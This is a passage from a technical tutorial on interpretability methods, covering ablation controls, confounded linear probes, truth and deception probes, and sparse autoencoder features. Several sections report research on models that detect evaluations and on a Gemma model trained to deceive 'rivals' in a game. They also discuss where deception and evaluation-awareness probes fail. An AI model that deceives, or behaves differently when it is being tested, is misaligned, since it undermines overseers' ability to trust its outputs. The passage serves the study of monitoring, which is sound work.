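A second, independent contrast helps identify what the selected units respond to. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding 48 stories about people in pain, paired with versions without the pain, and keeping only the units that the false-belief stories also select. For factual knowledge, one contrast could replace real landmarks with invented ones, and the other could keep the landmarks but ask about their height instead of their city. The two contrasts should use different subjects, so that a few unusual names can't determine both results.

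After choosing the units, the researcher needs to compare ablating them with ablating several other groups of units. Each comparison tests a different explanation for a drop in performance.

| Other units to ablate | What a similar drop in performance would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random units | Removing any units of that number does this much damage |
| Units with t-values near zero | The contrast does not identify the units that matter |
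| Units with the most negative t-values | Units that prefer the control prompts also contribute to the task |
| Units with equally large activations | The damage comes from removing large activations |
| Top units from a rival task's localizer | The units serve both tasks, or the model needs them for nearly everything |

The random group should include many draws, since a single draw may contain an outlier. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three, and Jamaa and colleagues used 15. Reporting the range is more informative than reporting the average alone, because the range shows whether disabling the selected units does more damage than disabling the worst random set.

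The rival localizer works best when the researcher tests both sets of units on both tasks. Jamaa and colleagues tested arithmetic units on false-belief questions but did not report the effect of theory-of-mind units on mathematics, so it is hard to tell whether the arithmetic units contribute especially to theory of mind or matter for most tasks. The measure $I$ would help if the researcher replaced the two languages with the two tasks. If intervening on the arithmetic units lowered accuracy by 12 points on both tasks, and intervening on the theory-of-mind units lowered it by 5 on both, $I$ would be zero. The arithmetic units would have the larger effect on theory of mind, but neither localizer would have found units specific to its task.

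## Training probes when format and content go together

A localizer scores each unit separately, while a probe takes a whole activation vector $h$ as input. The probe is usually linear: it computes a score $w^\top h + b$, and training adjusts the weights $w$ until the scores match the labels. Researchers then use the probe's accuracy to support a claim about location, for example that layer 24 represents whether a prompt is a test. But training only fits the scores to the labels, so the probe may rely on any feature that varies with them.

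### How an accurate probe can read the wrong feature

Suppose a prompt's content $c$ and its format $f$ each take the value +1 or −1. The model represents them along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, with strengths $s_c$ and $s_f$:

$$h = s_c\, c\, u + s_f\, f\, v$$

In the training set, content and format always agree, so both equal the label. Many sets of weights then classify every prompt correctly, including some that read only content and some that read only format. Standard training methods penalize large weights, and the smallest weights that do the job use each feature in proportion to its strength. The score is then proportional to

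$$s_c^2\, c + s_f^2\, f$$

If a probe weights each feature by its strength, and format is twice as strong as content, the probe's score is $c + 4f$, where $c$ and $f$ are +1 or −1 for content and format. Content and format match in every training prompt, so these prompts score +5 or −5 and the probe looks perfect. But a new prompt with positive content and negative format scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe gets the content wrong. A direction computed by subtracting average activations has the same problem, because it also weights each feature by its strength.

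Testing on a random 20% of the prompts wouldn't reveal this failure, because content and format go together in those prompts too. The failure also doesn't show that the content is missing from the activations, since a probe trained on different prompts could have detected it.

### What control tasks measure

The best-known check on probes addresses a different problem, which is whether a probe finds linguistic information in a model or just learns the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A powerful enough probe could recognize each word and memorize its usual part of speech.

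Their control task assigns each word a random tag from the same 45 options and keeps that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. The tags have no pattern, so the probe can only memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
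| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about where information is located. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognize.

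*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives the word the same tag everywhere, so the best way to solve the task is to memorize each word's tag.

Control tasks also don't detect a confound in the labels. Suppose every test prompt in a dataset is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message. A linear probe can get all the real labels right by using the format. Random labels have no connection to format, so the same probe does badly on the control task and its selectivity is high. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property, but this follows only if no other feature predicts the labels.

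A researcher who suspects a particular confound can build a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognize position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is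 a perfect ranking.

Shuffling works here because each position has both successes and failures. If every multiple-choice prompt has the label "test", shuffling the labels within that format changes nothing. The researcher then has to add prompts so that the format no longer predicts the label.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages and treated their success as evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them. But benchmark questions have rigid formats and user messages usually don't. Devbunova therefore varied context and format separately:

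| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and mathematics | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form text | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

Length was another possible cue. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests only 113. Devbunova sampled user requests to match the questions' lengths, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matching covers only the two groups in the usual comparison; the rewritten requests are slightly longer, and the dialogue lines are shorter.

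Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the user requests, and some of its rewrites included an answer. The usual probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had partly hidden the effect of format.

The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One learned from the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user requests, and the other from all four groups. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

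| Prompts | Correct label | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe is over 99% accurate on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but only about 51% accurate when all four groups count equally. Accuracy was nearly the same at the other layers reported. Tone doesn't explain the result, because the probe classified almost none of the user requests as evaluation after they were rewritten in a formal, academic style with the same structure. These results are strong evidence that the usual probe detects benchmark format.

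### Does the new probe recognize context or sources?

The test of the four-group probe doesn't show that the probe reads context, even though the repair looks successful. Devbunova used 80% of the pooled prompts for training and 20% for testing, so both sets came from the same sources. The probe could have learned to recognize each source and predict the label that goes with it.

A linear probe can do this easily. Suppose the activations from each of the four groups form a compact cluster. Unless the centres of the clusters all lie in one plane, a linear boundary can divide the clusters into any two sets, whatever the sets mean. Llama's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, far more than the three dimensions this requires.

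A variant of the position control would measure this. The researcher gives benchmark questions and original user requests one label, and dialogue lines and rewritten requests the other, so the labels match neither context nor format. If a probe learns these labels as accurately as the real ones, high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that the probe detects context.

Both groups of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, so they share topics that the probe could also use to tell them apart from the benchmarks. The dialogue group, which Devbunova describes as an approximation, contains only the first line of each conversation, without the test question that follows. If nothing in an opening line indicates a test, the probe's perfect score on this group more likely comes from MuTual's style.

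Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing model safety. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These prompts come from sources outside the training data, so the result is evidence against a general ability to recognize tests. It isn't conclusive, because a harmful request in a benchmark can look just like one from a real user.

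A better held-out source would contain both contexts in the same format. For example, testers and real users could send messages through the same chat interface, with some of each group's messages rewritten as benchmark questions. If people can't tell the two groups apart by reading the messages, there may be nothing for a probe to detect. If the four-group probe distinguished them in both formats, it would be detecting something about context. A score near chance would suggest that it had learned to recognize the sources it was trained on.

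In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts in a larger study. They ran their probe experiment in the opposite direction, training on another source and testing on the crossed prompts. For 10 Gemma models, AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, while the average over all layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60, close to chance. They chose the best layer using these same scores, so the best-layer figures are biased upward. Some signal may carry over between sources, but it is much weaker than the near-perfect results within Devbunova's dataset suggest.

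When models were asked directly whether each prompt was a test, the best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's study, fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed prompts. It classified benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified nearly all the rewritten user requests as tests.

Nayan and colleagues argue that models have an internal representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, trained on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). When they modified held-out questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. But the modifications added the same text to every question, such as a request for a particular output format or a statement that the AI is undergoing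 testing. Any wording that distinguished the two classes in the original questions was still there, so the result shows that the probe still works when text is added but doesn't show that it detects context independently of format.

A simpler probe based on average differences stayed near chance on the same questions. Nayan and colleagues conclude that this rules out leakage between training and test items, but we would also expect this result if logistic regression had found small cues specific to SAD that the averages miss.

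### Looking for truth without labels

Probes for truth have a similar history. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model knows without relying on human labels, which may be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns a probability to each version, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, and training minimizes

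$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The minimum discourages the probe from giving both versions a probability of 0.5. Before training, the method standardizes the "yes" and "no" activations separately, which removes the average difference between the two answer words. Across six models and 10 datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly.

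In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this objective isn't specific to knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than five words, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes the squared difference $(h - h)^2 = 0$, and the smaller of $h$ and $1 - h$ is also 0. This probe therefore satisfies the objective while ignoring whether the answer is true. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested that separately.

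In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods had worked well on the original prompts. With the extra word, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two other methods mostly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy.

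A more realistic version added a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect only whether the word at the end of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matches the one in Alice's opinion. Writing "Alice loved it" would help distinguish detecting her opinion from matching words, because the two words would no longer be identical.

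In the additive model used earlier, a contrast pair cancels whatever the question contributes to both versions but keeps every interaction between the question and the answer word. These interactions include both whether the answer is true and whether it matches Alice's opinion.

When Alice's opinion was only implied, the methods were less consistent. In the prompt, Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her answers about companies, and the rest predicted the correct ones. These probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other methods usually predicted the correct answers.

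Labels would solve the problem in the "Banana" and explicit-opinion experiments, because Farquhar and colleagues added those distractors independently of the review's sentiment. Labels don't help when a distractor always agrees with them.

### Truth and negation

Many truth probes are trained on affirmative sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", and they can fail badly on negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false in the same way in all sentences, and the other separates them in the opposite way when the sentences are negated.

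*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how to estimate both from four versions of each fact. The researcher subtracts the average activation on false sentences from the average on true ones, separately for affirmative sentences ($t_A$) and negated ones ($t_N$). The general and reversing directions are then

$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

Affirmative sentences alone give only $t_A$, which mixes the two. If we write $g$ and $q$ for the general and reversing parts, then $t_A = g + q$ and $t_N = g - q$. The difference between true and false negated sentences, as measured along $t_A$, is proportional to

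$$(g + q)^\top (g - q) = \|g\|^2 - \|q\|^2$$

The probe therefore works on negated sentences if the general part is larger and gives reversed answers if the reversing part is larger.

The reversing part has a simple possible explanation:

| Sentence | True? | Do the place names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is in Australia" | No | No |
| "Paris is not in France" | No | Yes |
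| "Paris is not in Australia" | Yes | No |

Truth and association always agree in affirmative sentences and always disagree in negated ones. A probe that detects only whether the names belong together would be right on every affirmative sentence and wrong on every negated one. A probe that detects only the word "not" would give all the negated sentences similar scores, so its AUROC on them would be near 0.5.

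Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the reversed pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative sentences was almost perfect on new affirmative sentences, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. The general direction dominated in the middle layers, where the probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

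A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences could therefore report that the model represents truth by layer 4. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the probes on early layers detect surface features linked to negation. Association between the names is a more specific explanation that fits the same results, but their experiments don't rule out other explanations.

These results also help with a disagreement over whether the probe or the model causes failures on negated sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more, but it tests each model at one selected layer and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Poulis and colleagues show that the outcome can change completely between layers of the same model, so a comparison between models needs to cover many layers.

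Training on both affirmative and negated statements is a clear improvement. In 52 scenarios where a model produced its own lies, the method in *Truth is Universal* detected them with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. But negation is only one feature that can correlate with truth. Poulis and colleagues found that placing "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement gave a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Results were consistent when both prompts ended with the same punctuation mark, so the final token didn't cause the difference.

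### When truth and the expected answer always agree

A deception probe has to distinguish the truth from the answer the model is about to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Two letters, chosen at random each time, stand for 0 and 1, so the probe can't rely on a fixed answer word.

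With an ally, the secret value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these trials receives identical labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or an answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so the same scores must satisfy

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

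Jayabahu used reward-based training to teach Gemma-2-9B the game, and the model deceived rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. By the formula, the same probe scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so its low truth score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

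The information was therefore still there. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed training set also had about twice as many examples. Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. A version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the secret, and a probe trained on its ally trials scored 0.815 for truth on rival trials.

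Since the prompt states the secret value, the mixed probe may just read a copy of it. Jayabahu addressed this with a version in which the model must work out the value by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 on this version and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is better evidence that the probe can read a value the model has computed.

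Researchers who retrain a probe for each condition and look only at those probes can also mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. These probes had AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained under one reference prompt ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one system prompt, both the retrained probe and the reference probe were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

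Keeping one probe fixed isn't always better. Probes trained on the game with a stated value scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, although new probes could read it perfectly in later layers. Reporting results for both fixed and new probes shows such differences.

### How much the training instructions matter

Some deception probes are trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive instead of actual lies. The researcher gives the model the same factual statement after "Pretend you are an honest person" and after "Pretend you are a deceptive person", and trains a probe to tell the two apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and token selections. They measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in the probes'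 performance on separate deception datasets.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instruction pair clearly matters a great deal, and the agreement between the two models makes this more convincing. The layer figure needs more caution, because the share of variance depends on the range of options tested, and the Gemma experiment included dozens of differently worded instruction pairs but only layers 20, 25 and 31. It doesn't show that layers rarely matter, especially since the reversal found by Poulis and colleagues occurred much earlier in their model.

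Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intention to deceive, but the variance figures are also consistent with each probe learning whatever distinguishes its two instructions. Jayabahu found that probes could separate honest from deceptive instructions even when the response stated no value, so there was no lie to detect. A probe's ability to tell the instructions apart is therefore not enough to show that it detects lying.

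Performance on other datasets varied widely. The default probe scored 0.374 on one set of questions where models have an incentive to lie about facts they know, while a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the better probe after seeing its results on that dataset, so some of the gain may be due to chance. They also trained probes on each of their 10 evaluation datasets. On nine, these probes scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples from the same dataset, while the default probe averaged 0.689 across all 10. Near-perfect accuracy within one dataset is easy to obtain and is weak evidence of what a probe detects.

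### Building and reporting a crossed training set

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a statement about a landmark's location is true. Eight sentences make a good starting point:

| Landmark | "is in Rome" | "is not in Rome" | "is in Paris" | "is not in Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum | True | False | False | True |
| The Louvre | False | True | True | False |

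Each landmark, each city and the word "not" appear equally often in true and false sentences. So do pairs of names that belong together, such as the Colosseum and Rome. None of these features alone predicts the label. The full dataset repeats the pattern with many landmarks and cities, and the researcher can then proceed as follows:

1. Write every sentence in several templates, and use each template equally often for both labels.
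2. Collect sentences from several sources, with both labels in each source. Keep at least one source, and some landmarks and templates, entirely out of training.
3. Match length within every combination of label and format. Then train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and word counts alone. If it predicts the labels well, a surface cue remains.
4. Train the probe on an arbitrary grouping of the sources as well. If it learns this just as easily, only the results on the held-out source can support the claim.
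5. Choose the layer on separate data and fix it before the final test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this for all 10 of its probes, and also matches the length and format of the negative examples used to train six of them.
6. Train a probe on the usual, uncrossed data with the same number of examples, so that a larger training set can't explain the improvement.

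The final test should read activations the same way as in training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) computes its probe from answer tokens but scores new prompts by averaging over prompt tokens. It warns that a positive score therefore can't simply be interpreted as "more like an evaluation".

The chance level also needs measuring, because choosing the best of many layers can produce a good score even when the labels are meaningless. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the truth direction in a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.938. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.588, and 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.664. By that standard, an AUROC of 0.63 at the best layer would be weak evidence.

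Researchers should report results separately for each combination of label, format and source. When they compare prompts or models, they should include results from both a fixed probe and probes retrained for each condition. For probes based on instructions, they should give the range of results across several instruction pairs.

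## Testing a located component on new wording, formats and languages

Even a carefully crossed set of prompts covers only some of the ways people express a fact, so a component that passes every control on those prompts may still depend on a phrase or layout that they all share. Two further tests can help detect this. A cue-only test puts the suspected surface cues into text that lacks the content, where the component should not respond. A transfer test keeps the content and changes the form, and the component should still respond.

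For a neuron that seems to respond to the Colosseum's location, the prompts could be:

| Test | Prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | "The word 'Colosseum' has nine letters" | Keeps the name, drops the location |
| Cue-only | "The bakery is in the city of" | Keeps the template, drops the landmark |
| Transfer | "Which city has the Colosseum? (a) Paris (b) Rome" | Format |
| Transfer | "Il Colosseo si trova nella città di" | Language |
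| Transfer | "The ruins of the arena where Roman emperors watched gladiators are in" | Wording, including the name |

Neither test is enough alone, because a neuron that is active on all text passes every transfer test, and a neuron that is never active passes every cue-only test.

### Reasoning features and the words that activate them

Much of the recent work on cue-only tests concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

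$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers hope that features will be easier to interpret than single neurons. They usually name a feature by comparing the texts on which it is active with other texts, so the name can be wrong for the same reasons as conclusions drawn from other contrasts.

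Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that appear to represent reasoning. They compared passages of written-out reasoning, such as step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, with general web text, cutting every passage to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The top 100 features had an average $d$ of 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset, which is conventionally a medium to large difference. But written reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "let's" and "therefore", and a feature for any of these would rank highly too.

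To check this, they found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried eight versions. The simplest added three tokens, about 5% of the passage, while others added short sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They then classified each feature by the version that raised its activation most. The table gives the results for the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

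| Effect of inserting tokens | Share of the top 100 features, average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper reports that 45% to 90% of features responded to the tokens across 22 configurations, but that range covers only these 14. Including the other eight, which used Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 or a different ranking, widens the range to between 43% and 96%. In Gemma 2, only 1% to 8% of the features showed a large effect. The general result holds in every configuration, but how strongly the features depend on single words varies a lot between models.

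In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, inserting the tokens into web text raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The medians were further apart (26 for web text, 69 with the tokens and 144 for reasoning), so the tokens did not fully reproduce the typical response. The experiment also had no control with three random tokens inserted. Any three stray tokens at the start of a passage make it odd, and this control would have shown how much of the rise comes from that oddness.

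A feature that responds to inserted words could also respond to reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining features from each configuration. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to, wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum.

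Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. One feature was strongly active on a model's narration of how it would work out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It was also active on a passage about stocking a break room that used "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly", but not on a plain paraphrase of the narration that does the same subtraction. This is convincing evidence that the feature responds to a style of narration.

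Some of the other counterexamples are weaker. Gemini labeled a sentence about hikers who "first need to navigate the steep ridge" as text without reasoning, but planning a route arguably involves reasoning, so a feature for plans should activate on it. The paraphrases are better evidence in this case, because the feature also did not activate on the same plan in different words.

The search also stops after three counterexamples of each kind, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. There was no positive control, such as a feature built to follow meaning, to show what a genuine feature would score. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of contrast, so a model could still represent reasoning across many features.

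Ablation raises a similar problem. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the three most active features associated with written reasoning, and the model's use of LaTeX math notation fell sharply. The paper infers that reasoning and formatting do not rely on independent modules, but suppressing features for the layout of a worked solution would produce the same drop.

### Why sparsity may favour word cues

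Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why SAEs might pick up word cues. Suppose that every activation on reasoning text contains a fixed cue of strength $a$ along one direction, such as the presence of "wait". The rest of the reasoning varies from passage to passage. Its total size is $b$, and it is spread at random over $m$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to the cue. The SAE chooses a code $z$ that minimizes

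$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activation. When the directions are perpendicular, the best code moves each coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than $\lambda/2$.

Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and is easy to detect. If the varying part covers 4 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.5, and about half of that part's squared length survives. If it covers 100 directions, a typical coordinate is only 0.1. Most coordinates then fall below the threshold of 0.2, and about 1% survives. In general, the expected squared length that survives is at most

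$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This bound falls exponentially as $m$ grows. A related result covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty.

The argument depends on the assumption that only the cue is stable. If backtracking had its own direction that stayed the same however it was worded, the SAE would keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The mathematics therefore shows how an SAE can favor a word cue when nothing else about reasoning is constant. Whether this holds in real models has to be tested, and Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

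### A feature that survived the loss of its cues

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) responds to this finding by training SAEs on a model's activations averaged over 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. Ordinary SAEs encode one token at a time, which favours features that represent individual words. One version of the new SAE reconstructs the average itself, and another predicts the average of the neighbouring passage.

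Their test uses both kinds of prompt described at the start of this section. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, they used one set of passages to choose one feature from each SAE. They set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A language model then rewrote 100 held-out passages in two ways, once keeping the reasoning but removing cue words such as "wait", and once keeping the cue words but removing the reasoning.

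For backtracking, the feature from the SAE that reconstructs averages responded to 66% of the rewrites without cues. The features from two token-level SAEs responded to under 5%, no more than the cutoff allows on ordinary documents. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE can contain a feature that detects a kind of reasoning even without its usual words. Results on the original passages alone would have been misleading, since one of the token-level SAEs had the highest detection rate there.

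The results are weaker when all five kinds of reasoning are combined. The summary score averages the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly rejects. A feature that is never active scores 50%, because it rejects every cue-only passage but detects no cue-free ones. The two token-level SAEs scored below that, at 46.6% and 25.9%. Three SAEs that combine the two training goals scored 59.2% to 64.0%.

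The cue-only passages also bias the comparison towards the new SAEs. Wang and colleagues made sure these passages contained the words that activated the two token-level features, but did not do the same for the features from the averaged activations. Those features may depend on cues of their own. For example, a passage about a plan that fails tends to mention obstacles and returning, and the rewrites without reasoning dropped those events. The 66% result doesn't depend on the cue-only passages, but this vocabulary could explain part of it too. A fairer test would include the words most associated with each feature in its cue-only passages.

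Features that encode longer spans of text can still capture surface form. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trains an SAE on whole reasoning steps, and its features predict a step's length and first token almost perfectly. They contain information about the step that token-level features lack, but much of it is about the step's surface form.

### When the autoencoder causes the silence

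A feature can also fail a transfer test because of how the SAE selects features. Many SAEs score every feature and keep only the $k$ highest at each token. If a paraphrase slightly lowers a feature's score, or raises another feature's, the feature can drop from active to zero even though the model's activation has barely changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in GPT-2 that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Features that were active on at least half of all inputs nearly always stayed active. For rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the share that stayed active was 64.5% with $k = 32$ and 49.7% with $k = 128$, while the total number of features in the SAE made little difference. The features closest to the cutoff became inactive on the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for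 those furthest above it.

Researchers looking for a single fact or concept are most likely to want rare features. If a rare feature stops activating after a paraphrase, the researcher should check its score before the cutoff is applied and how far above the cutoff it was on the original text. A small drop below the cutoff probably doesn't explain the counterexamples Ma and colleagues found, because they paraphrased the passages with the highest activations. It could easily affect a study that counts a feature as present whenever its activation is above zero.

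### A cause that is tied to one format

Attention heads can fail a transfer test without becoming inactive. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found heads that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt and keep working in a new format, even though their outputs change almost completely.

A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with an opposite such as "dirty". To find the attention heads responsible, Opiełka and colleagues break the pattern with a prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then replace one head's output on the broken prompt with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. They add up the outputs of the few heads with the largest effects to get a function vector. Earlier researchers had found that function vectors carry over to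 new contexts, and often treated them as representing the task itself.

Opiełka and colleagues compared these heads with others they chose by representational similarity analysis, a method from brain research. They used it to check whether a head's outputs are most alike for prompts with the same concept. The invented example below has two concepts, opposites and past tense, each in two formats.

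| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, open-ended; opposites, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Past tense, open-ended; past tense, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
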